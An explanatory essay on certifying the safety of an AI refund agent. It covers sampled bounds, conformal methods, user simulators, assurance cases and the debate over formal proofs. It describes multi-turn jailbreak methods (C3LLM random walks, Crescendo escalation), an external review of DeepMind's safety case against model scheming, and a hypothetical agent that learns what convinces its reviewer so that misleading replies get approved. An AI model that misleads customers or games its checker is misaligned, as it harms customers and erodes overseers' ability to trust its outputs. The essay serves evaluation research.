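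A guarantee based on sampled conversations is weaker than a proof. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. Results on a fixed set of tests cover the fewest, and a proof about the software boundary covers every action an agent could request. A sampled guarantee falls between these and covers a distribution, which specifies how likely each possible conversation is.

### Three thousand clean conversations

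Suppose the agent talks customers out of valid claims at some unknown rate p. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean run would have been a surprise, so the shop can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest rate it cannot reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
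|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

With 8,000 valid claims a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would affect eight customers a year, and R2 allows none. The shop would need 375 years of real claims to establish a bound of one in a million. Common failures are easier to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1%, which is fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

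When some conversations fail, testers often use the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. For k failures in n conversations, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that chance. Three failures in 3,000 conversations give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. If no conversations fail, the upper end is about 3.7/n, because the interval splits the remaining 5% between its two ends. Weaker claims need far fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 runs without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time.

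All of this assumes that the test conversations are independent draws from those the agent will later have. If the 3,000 conversations come from 100 customers, and each customer always gets the same result, they count as only 100 conversations and the bound is 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither count can simply be used as n. A reported rate of 0% gives no bound unless the number of trials is also reported.

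Testing may also miss some kinds of failure entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a new kind, based mainly on how many kinds have appeared exactly once. If six kinds have appeared exactly once in 3,000 conversations, a standard estimate is that 6/3,000 = 0.2% of further conversations will show a new kind. The paper's bound stays valid throughout the test, so the tester can stop at any point. Clopper–Pearson intervals don't allow this, because a tester who waits for a lucky stretch before stopping will too often get an interval that misses the true rate.

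### A guarantee about the next conversation

Conformal methods use past cases to make a guarantee about the next one, without a theory of how the cases arise. Suppose the shop has scored 99 past conversations for how badly the agent misled the customer. The guarantee requires the next conversation to be exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the five worst is 5%. It will therefore be no worse than the 95th of the old scores, counting from the best, with at least 95% probability.

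The 5% is an average, however, so it could be 1% for nine customers in ten and 41% for the tenth. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) acknowledges this limit and adds that updating the model after calibration breaks exchangeability. The turns of one conversation aren't exchangeable either, since each depends on what came before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying the method separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run.

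A variant called conformal risk control lets a system withhold doubtful answers. The agent attaches a confidence score to each reply, and a member of staff handles those below a threshold that the shop has set using past cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much any such method must withhold. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the minimum is

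(μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 10% of the agent's replies are misleading and the shop will accept 1% among those the agent sends, staff must take over at least 9.1% of all replies. That minimum assumes a perfect score, which would withhold only misleading replies. Real scores also flag good replies, so the true share is higher.

Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. At strict targets, the best of three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and settings. In 16 further tests, Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model was wrong more often than the target allowed. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of these tests. A monitor given the true outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16. The shop could run such a monitor only if it found out how customers fared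 after each reply sent and how they would have fared after each reply withheld.

### Conversations drawn from a graph

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole conversations. Its method, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal, such as a cyberattack. Language models write milder questions related to the goal, and the researchers keep 100. A program links questions with similar meanings to form a graph, and a conversation is a random walk on this graph that never repeats a question. The tested model answers each question with the earlier exchanges in its context, and another language model judges whether any answer reveals the harmful information. The researchers sample 50 conversations and calculate the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation reveals it.

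They used four ways of choosing the questions. The table shows the median intervals for three 2025 models across 40 cybercrime goals.

| How the program chooses questions | Nova Premier | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question at random, sometimes with text meant to defeat safeguards | 0–7.1% | 2.8–20.5% | 72.1–93.5% |
| A walk between linked questions | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% | 47.2–75.3% |
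| A walk that ends close to the harmful goal | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |
| A walk that tends to back off after a refusal and advance after an answer | 0–7.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |

An interval of 0–7.1% is the best result that 50 conversations can give. The table also shows how much a certificate depends on its distribution. The first way of choosing questions was the most effective against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. Each interval applies to a questioner who picks at random from the same hundred questions. A real attacker can keep trying until one conversation works and then repeat it, so even a very low rate offers little protection.

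### From one reply to twenty turns

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds how often a language model gives a bad reply to a given prompt, without relying on sampling. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *BEAVER* uses these probabilities to explore the possible replies, starting with the most likely. If the finished replies that obey a rule have a total probability of 90%, those that break it have 2%, and the other 8% remains unexplored, then the model obeys the rule with a probability between 90% and 98%. These bounds have no sampling error, but the method needs access to the model's probabilities and a program that can check the rule from the reply alone.

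In tests on five open models, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues still rely on sampling. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution were risky. The calculation therefore leaves uncertainty about what people will ask the model, although it removes uncertainty about what the model will write.

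The simplest way to extend a bound from one reply to a conversation is to multiply the bounds for each reply, as Dalrymple and colleagues do for the errors of a world model. A bound of 99% per reply then becomes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, over 20 replies.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this by grouping similar conversations into "modes". Staying within a mode may be much safer than moving between modes. In one of their examples, a turn within a mode is 98% safe, a move is 70% safe, and a 20-turn conversation contains three moves. The bound is then

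0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 24%,

compared with less than 0.1% if every turn had to count as a move. The gain depends on limiting the number of moves, which an attacker may be able to increase by changing the subject.

Liu and colleagues also propose a persistence rate, the worst-case chance that a reply is safe and keeps most of the current safety margin. They claim a better bound whenever this rate is higher than the worst-case chance that a reply is safe. It cannot be higher under their definitions, because every reply that counts toward the persistence rate is also safe. For one model they report a persistence rate of 0.79 and a worst-case chance of a safe reply of 0.78, a difference that must come from how they estimated the two rates.

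The table compares their bounds with the results of 100 test conversations using Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. All the models are old.

| Model and number of turns | Bound from multiplying | Liu and colleagues' bound | Conversations that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 turns | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 10 turns | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 turns | 18% | 28% | 58% |
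| LLaMA-2-7B, 20 turns | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Counting whole conversations gives a higher figure. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 of 100 conversations, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its rate of safe conversations is 69%, but this applies only to this version of Crescendo. The certificate is meant to cover any attacker whose messages stay within five single-character edits of a set of reference messages. That includes typos such as "refnud" but not a new story about a broken cup. Crescendo's messages also fall outside this limit, so the last column doesn't test the guarantee.

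### How a simulated customer works

Real conversations are slow to collect, and each failure of R2 costs a customer money. A user simulator can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench, the best-known test that uses simulated users, in 2024. It has since added versions for voice calls and for searching large collections of company documents.

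In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer. One airline task describes a woman who wants to change her latest booking to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline won't change it, she wants to cancel and rebook. The instructions also describe her as concise. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the airline's rules, such as a ban on changing the cheapest tickets, and tools for looking up and altering bookings. The simulated customer writes a message, the agent uses its tools or replies, and the two continue until the conversation ends.

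A program then scores the result. The agent passes if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task requires (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The original benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well as to the agent. When a phone company's agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, she changes a setting on a simulated phone, and the phone's state determines what she sees next. The language model playing the customer therefore has less to invent. Some tasks also add a persona, such as a customer who knows little about technology. In a review, 16% of conversations from the phone-company tasks contained a simulator error, and 6% contained a critical one. For the original retail tasks, the figures were 40% and 12%.

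Later simulators do better. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two reviewers found critical simulator errors in 4 of 194 conversations, such as customers inventing their verification details. If those conversations were independent, the true rate would be between 0.6% and 5.2%. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, compared the error rates of several models to choose its simulator, and checked that the simulator did not make fewer errors when the agent ran on the same model. But even at a 2% rate, critical simulator errors would affect about 60 of 3,000 conversations, while an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would fail in about three. The shop would have to review every apparent failure by hand, and some simulator errors could hide real failures.

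An error here is a departure from the script, which is a serious limitation for R2. If the script has the customer persist until she gets her £30, the agent can never talk her out of claiming. If it has her give up at the first difficulty, almost any reply will discourage her. If it leaves the decision open, the test measures how easily one language model discourages another. R1 doesn't have this problem, because the simulated payment records show whether the agent paid without approval.

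### Simulated societies and markets

Separate conversations can't test R3, the limit on fraud over a year, because people who cheat can tell others what works. A simulated society puts many simulated people in one setting and lets them affect each other. Each person has attributes, such as age and income, and a memory of past events from which the program retrieves relevant entries. Interaction rules determine who can contact whom, what they can do and what changes as a result. A simulated market adds rules for exchanging goods and money, and often rules for reputations.

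*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds such societies from a written request. The system first turns the request into a detailed specification, then collects data to match: people from surveys and censuses, places from online maps and weather records, and social ties from real networks. A language model writes the simulation by combining 26 fixed operations, such as sending a message, storing a memory or transferring resources. In one operation, a language model makes a decision for a simulated person. Ordinary code handles everything that follows a fixed rule.

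For R3, the shop could give each simulated customer an account, a memory and a few friends. A customer who gets £40 for a false claim might message her friends about it. They would store the tip in memory, and a language model would determine whether they also make false claims.

On 193 test requests, including some about markets and reputation, ABSClaw averaged 168.6 points out of 200, compared with 148.9 for the better of two rival systems. The fixed operations also made the results less dependent on which language model wrote the program. The points reflect whether the simulation runs, follows the request and gives plausible results according to a language-model judge, so a simulated society could score well without resembling a real one. He and colleagues therefore also compared three simulations with real events. For Scotland's 2026 election, they simulated 60 voters in each of 73 constituencies.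 Matching the voters to local census data reduced the average error in the parties' vote shares from 16.9 to 9.1 percentage points.

ABSClaw was able to run 13 simulations with half a million to five million people each by using an add-on that makes fewer calls to the language model. The people in a simulation influence each other, so they are not independent samples. A simulated year with 100,000 orders is therefore a single observation of R3. To show with 95% confidence that R3 fails in less than 1% of simulated years, the shop needs about 300 simulated years without a failure, or 30 million orders.

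Even then, the answer depends on how readily the simulated friends act on a tip. Say 100 customers cheat unprompted, and each successful cheat leads on average to r more. The total is 100/(1 − r). At r = 0.8 there are 500 fraudulent refunds and R3 holds, but at r = 0.9 there are 1,000 and it fails. Running more simulated years makes the total more precise for the simulated value of r, but can't show whether that value is right for real customers.

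### A certificate about simulated people

Suppose the agent gets through 3,000 conversations with simulated people without talking any of them out of a valid claim. The certificate then means that, with 95% confidence, this version of the agent would fail in at most 0.1% of the conversations this simulator generates from these tasks, as this judge counts failures.

To extend the bound to real customers, the shop has to know how different their conversations are. Let D be the largest gap, for any feature a conversation can have, between the share of real conversations with that feature and the share of simulated ones. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. Failing is one such feature, so

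real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D.

If D is 5 percentage points, 3,000 clean conversations give a bound of 5.1% for real customers, and three million lower it only to 5.0001%. The Scottish simulation's 9.1-point error is the same kind of distance, measured only on votes.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies certificates for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that audits do not test the assumptions needed to transfer a result from one setting to another. Measuring D, the difference between simulated and real users, requires data from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has begun to measure such differences on τ-bench. D may also change once customers get used to the agent.

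A failure in simulation is easier to interpret than a run with no failures. If the agent tells a simulated customer with a valid claim that she has none, the shop knows that its agent can make this false statement, and can fix the agent before it says the same to a real customer.

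## The case against proofs about people

A shop without a trustworthy model of its customers could also stop trying to prove anything about them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds recommends something close to this. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to search for inputs that break their programs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used in AI safety, but that many papers greatly overstate what it can do.

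Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model only moves the problem. To show that its agent is safe, the shop now has to show that its model matches the world closely enough. Anyone who doubts that the agent treats customers fairly will also doubt the shop's theory of why customers give up. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't happen. For example, the shop could list "the agent gives a customer the wrong deadline" and have its software check every date, which requires no theory of customers.

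Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that models of complex systems can ever be complete enough for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann quotes him at length in her reply to both critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He expects proofs to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that the craft would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also argues that a proof needs more data about the starting state than anyone can collect.

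He accepts that AI will help with proving, but thinks modelling and specification are harder. The recent AI-written proofs about software libraries fit this view.

### Which objections are about people

Most of these objections apply to any model, including the one behind the braking car. They are much harder to answer for customers.

| Objection | Braking car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model may not match the world | Brake tests and a safety margin cover most of the gap | Nobody knows how large the gap is |
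| Nobody knows the starting state exactly | Speed and distance within a known error are enough | The agent can't see what a customer believes or how patient she is |
| The specification may leave something out | "The gap never shrinks to zero" leaves out little | "Talked out of" depends on what she would otherwise have done |
| The proof may describe a different system from the one in use | Inspections and signed software help | The same remedies help |

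A further objection applies only to people. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which sets out a programme of work on proofs, one reader asks how anybody could define whether a person has been "subverted" without referring to her goals. A payment system is compromised if it sends money without authorisation, and software can check that. But if the agent tells a customer that her parcel will arrive tomorrow and she drops her claim, the reply helped her if the parcel is on its way and harmed her if it is lost.

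Even simple objects have been hard to verify. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that this would not succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified a design and built at least three copies by the end of 2026, or if somebody then picks one. Goldhaber later put his own chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started. The lack of a project shows how little work people have done on the problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether such a lock is possible. Another commenter expected defining "picking" to be a large part of the difficulty.

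### The replies

Ammann repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' answer that every safety method rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. She adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value, and this doesn't require complete data about the starting state.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. She suggests checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. If no pair of proteins would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since cautious models usually reject some safe things.

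This is a good answer for physical systems where somebody can justify a bound. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal but turned down an offer to be a co-author. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the idea that such bounds could be both sound and informative "risible", and the programme "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it. That is too strong as a general verdict, because the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance use bounds of this kind and exposed faults in a real design.

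He has a point about customers, though, because a bound that lets them do anything is sound but useless for R2. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. One reader suggests assuming that people are safe from any message carrying less than N bits of information and limiting the AI to N yes-or-no answers, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N. For R2, even one bit is too much, because a false "no" is enough to make a customer think she has no claim.

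Ammann largely concedes this point. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out. She also doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that science already describes well.

The exception for actions that average out could help with R3, the limit on fraud. If the agent pays every claim, and each of the 92,000 customers without a valid claim has a 1% chance of cheating, then on average 920 will cheat. If customers decide independently, the chance that 1,000 or more cheat, which would break R3, is about 0.4%. But if they belong to groups of 100 friends who all do the same thing, the chance is about 44%, although the average is still 920. Averaging does not help with R2, because R2 protects every customer.

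The concession also supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. A refund agent that writes its own messages is the kind of AI many companies now use, and it falls outside the domains Ammann recommends.

In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, argues instead that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the system's flaws. He concludes that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify, rather than try to verify whatever they already have.

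Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he never proposed this. In his proposal, a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else.

The shop's twenty approved replies follow the same design. The proof is easy, but somebody has to decide which replies belong on the list, and that decision depends on how customers react. Omohundro's method limits how many judgements the shop has to make about people, which is a benefit, but it doesn't make those judgements correct. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety* (2025), written by someone who works on such proofs, also concedes that they can only show that a system meets its specification.

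### The danger of a good model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give reasons to avoid modeling people even if it can be done accurately. They argue that a system that models people well is close in design to one that manipulates them.

Suppose that, to prove R2, the shop builds a model that predicts how many customers will drop a valid claim after reading a draft reply. The agent writes ten drafts and sends the one with the lowest predicted number. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, or a manager who wants to cut refunds reverses it deliberately, the same software will send the most discouraging draft. Any model good enough to prove R2 has to identify discouraging replies, and a dishonest shop would want that information.

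Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that such a system makes checking less reliable. Their example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good to people probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, the design may look good without being good. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which makes her score a less reliable measure of how well she knows the subject.

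Suppose 10% of the agent's draft replies are misleading, and a colleague who checks them approves 95% of the honest ones and 20% of the misleading ones. About 2.3% of approved replies are then misleading. If the agent learns what convinces the colleague, and she approves 80% of the misleading drafts, the figure rises to 8.6% even though she checks as carefully as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss several difficulties with their proposal. It isn't obvious how to make good use of an AI that knows nothing about people. Most useful tasks reveal something about what people want anyway, and explicit instructions tend to leave out things people care about. They don't regard their arguments as decisive, and mainly want more research on systems without human models.

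A more basic reply is that the refund agent already contains some model of people, because its language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If the shop refuses to build one for checking, the checker will lack the knowledge of people that the agent still has. If the shop does build one, it could keep it in a separate system that the agent cannot consult, and use it only to select the twenty approved replies.

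That reduces the danger without removing it. If the shop rejects drafts until one passes, it will tend to end up with one that fools the test. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than when the AI itself optimises against a model of its judges.

### An assurance case for R2

In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds writes that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social surroundings. He wants developers to extend current methods, including experiments and formal verification, guided by what works in practice. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already combine such different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It also lists defeaters, doubts that could overturn a step.

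The shop could write one for the weaker version of R2, which allows the agent's replies to raise the share of dropped claims by at most one percentage point.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers deciding whether to claim receive only the twenty approved replies | A proof about the shop's software |
| 2 | In a trial, these replies raised the share of dropped claims by at most one point | A randomised comparison with neutral replies |
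| 3 | Customers over the next three months will react as those in the trial did | An assumption about people, supported by staged release and monitoring |
| Conclusion | Over the next three months, the replies will raise the share by at most one point | Steps 1 to 3 |

Step 3 is the assumption a world model would also need, so Ammann is right on this point. The shop can support the assumption with several kinds of imperfect evidence, and weaken its conclusion if that evidence turns out to be poor.

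The evidence is harder to collect than it looks from the table. A trial with 10,000 customers in each group needs 20,000 valid claims, which takes two and a half years at 8,000 claims a year. The earliest results will therefore be old by the time the shop relies on them.

Staged release means giving the agent a small share of the work first. If it handles a tenth of claims for a month, it will see about 67 valid ones. Normally 12% of customers drop such claims, or about eight people, whom the shop could find by phoning everyone in the group. If the rate jumped to 27%, about 18 people would give up and the shop would notice. If it rose to 13%, the expected number would go from 8.0 to 8.7, a change too small to detect from a month's calls. Monitoring can therefore catch a large increase quickly but cannot confirm that the agent stays within the one-point limit.

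If the shop is liable to customers whom its agent misled, it also has a financial reason to find bad replies early. But a customer who doesn't know she was misled won't ask for compensation, so the shop might pay very little even if its agent often breaks R2.

### How well assurance cases expose errors

The quality of an assurance case depends on the people who challenge it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, all of whom relied on review. Only five described checking the argument step by step, and some doubted how far review can be trusted. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), review is usually manual and slow, and authors may wrongly assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

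Written safety cases also often omit doubts about their arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collected published safety arguments and frequently found partial cases that mentioned no such doubts, or "defeaters". *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) cites an earlier literature review which found that engineers mostly assess safety evidence by qualitative judgement.

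The most detailed evidence about AI comes from an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months on the review. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter DeepMind's natural bias towards its own conclusion.

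The reviewers found gaps at almost every level. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, or specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to a small team or to all of Google's about 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use.

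One of the weakest steps was DeepMind's assumption that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues found little support for this beyond a short analogy with human employees. As a counterexample, they cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

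The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a case that they consider unusually clear. How many gaps they missed is unknown, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the case. The shop could test its own reviewers by planting mistakes in a copy of its case and counting how many the reviewers find. One such mistake could be a trial that left out customers who never replied.

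## How closely simulated people match real ones

Error-free simulated conversations are evidence that an agent is safe for real customers only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones. In 2026, several teams measured how closely the two match, starting with the benchmark that agent developers use most.

### 451 people take the simulator's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States in March 2026 to play the customer in τ-bench. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. Both the recruits and 31 language-model simulators dealt with an agent running on GPT-5.2.

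The team summed up the comparison in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: how customers write, how much information they give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several habits. If a habit appears in a share M of the simulator's messages and a share H of people's, it scores

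100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

People wrote 29% of their messages in three words or fewer and GPT-4o wrote 1%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 2/30, or about 7. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated and real people match on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely a language model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

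| Who plays the customer | Writing style, out of 100 | Average gap in the agent's success rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 10.1 points | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 points | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models did not reliably match people more closely. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

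The simulators' main fault was that they were too cooperative. When the task was to return an air purifier, the human customer typed only a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained itself in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person twice answered "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Such cooperative customers make the agent's task easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

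The team tried to fix this on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's row looks odd. It did not write like a person, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human ones as the agent's rates with a second group of people. The study is too small to make much of this. If the tasks were spread evenly over the five levels of difficulty, chance alone would put two identical groups of people about 8 points apart. Nobody could detect a 5-point error in a simulator from these data.

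### Too pessimistic about hard tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (January 2026) found a less uniform error. The researchers ran the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points just by switching simulators.

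People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then worked through 18 of the tasks. The researchers had run the agent on each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five simulated runs. The simulator therefore understated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones.

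This is compatible with the general inflation the Carnegie Mellon team found, because that inflation is an average. The simulated success rates on the 18 tasks average 50% by design, and the American participants averaged 45.2%, so the simulator overestimated success by about 5 points overall. Grade by grade, it was off by 15.1 points on average, but some of those errors cancelled. Simulated customers will therefore make a benchmark of mostly moderately hard tasks look too easy, and could make one full of very hard tasks look too hard. The two studies also used different agents.

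Some of the grade-by-grade pattern may be luck. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it still has a 17% chance of failing all five simulated runs. Its later results will then look better than its grade, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer.

Luck of that kind does not explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though the second included only 22 people of that age. Differences between the countries, by contrast, were small and could be due to chance. A shop that tested its agent only on simulated customers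 would get the least accurate results for the customers its agent served worst. R2, the rule against talking customers out of valid claims, applies equally to them.

### Customers who walk away

The people in both studies were playing roles. A volunteer told to return an air purifier never has to decide whether returning it is worth the trouble, which is the decision R2 is about.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones who were deciding whether to buy. It uses 2,790 conversations in which a language model tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to parents, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, then compared the simulator's next message with the one the parent had written. A separate language model rated both messages on a five-step scale from resistance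 to a decision to buy.

The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps too keen for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 steps too keen for those who did not. The real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for the simulated ones. Real people wrote that they were busy and then stopped replying, while the simulated ones asked about the price. Chen got similar results with Claude and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the simulator. A language model did the grading, and all the conversations come from one company, but this is the closest anyone has come to testing the behaviour that R2 depends on.

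Suppose a simulator also underestimates by half the share of customers who abandon a refund claim. If a discouraging reply really raises that share from 12% to 27%, the simulation would show a rise from 6% to 13.5%, and the shop would see only half the harm.

Simulated customers may also object to errors that real customers would miss. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared two GPT and two Claude simulators with real users of a chatbot. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated, but this made much less difference to the main GPT simulator. Whether it objected depended far more on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. The other three simulators behaved more like the real users. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that her deadline has passed, a simulator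 like the main GPT one may dispute this and keep asking for the refund, whereas many real customers wouldn't know the agent was wrong.

### The right total from the wrong people

Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. This cut its average error to a fifth of what it had been, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulator now sounded more reluctant whether or not the real person had been, so it made eventual buyers seem less interested than they really were. The average error hid this because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

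The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose 12 of 100 real customers drop their claims after a certain reply, and so do 12 of their 100 simulated counterparts. If the simulator picks its 12 at random, only one or two of them will typically match real customers who gave up. The shop has the correct total for that reply but has learned nothing about what makes customers give up, so it has little reason to trust the simulated total for the next reply.

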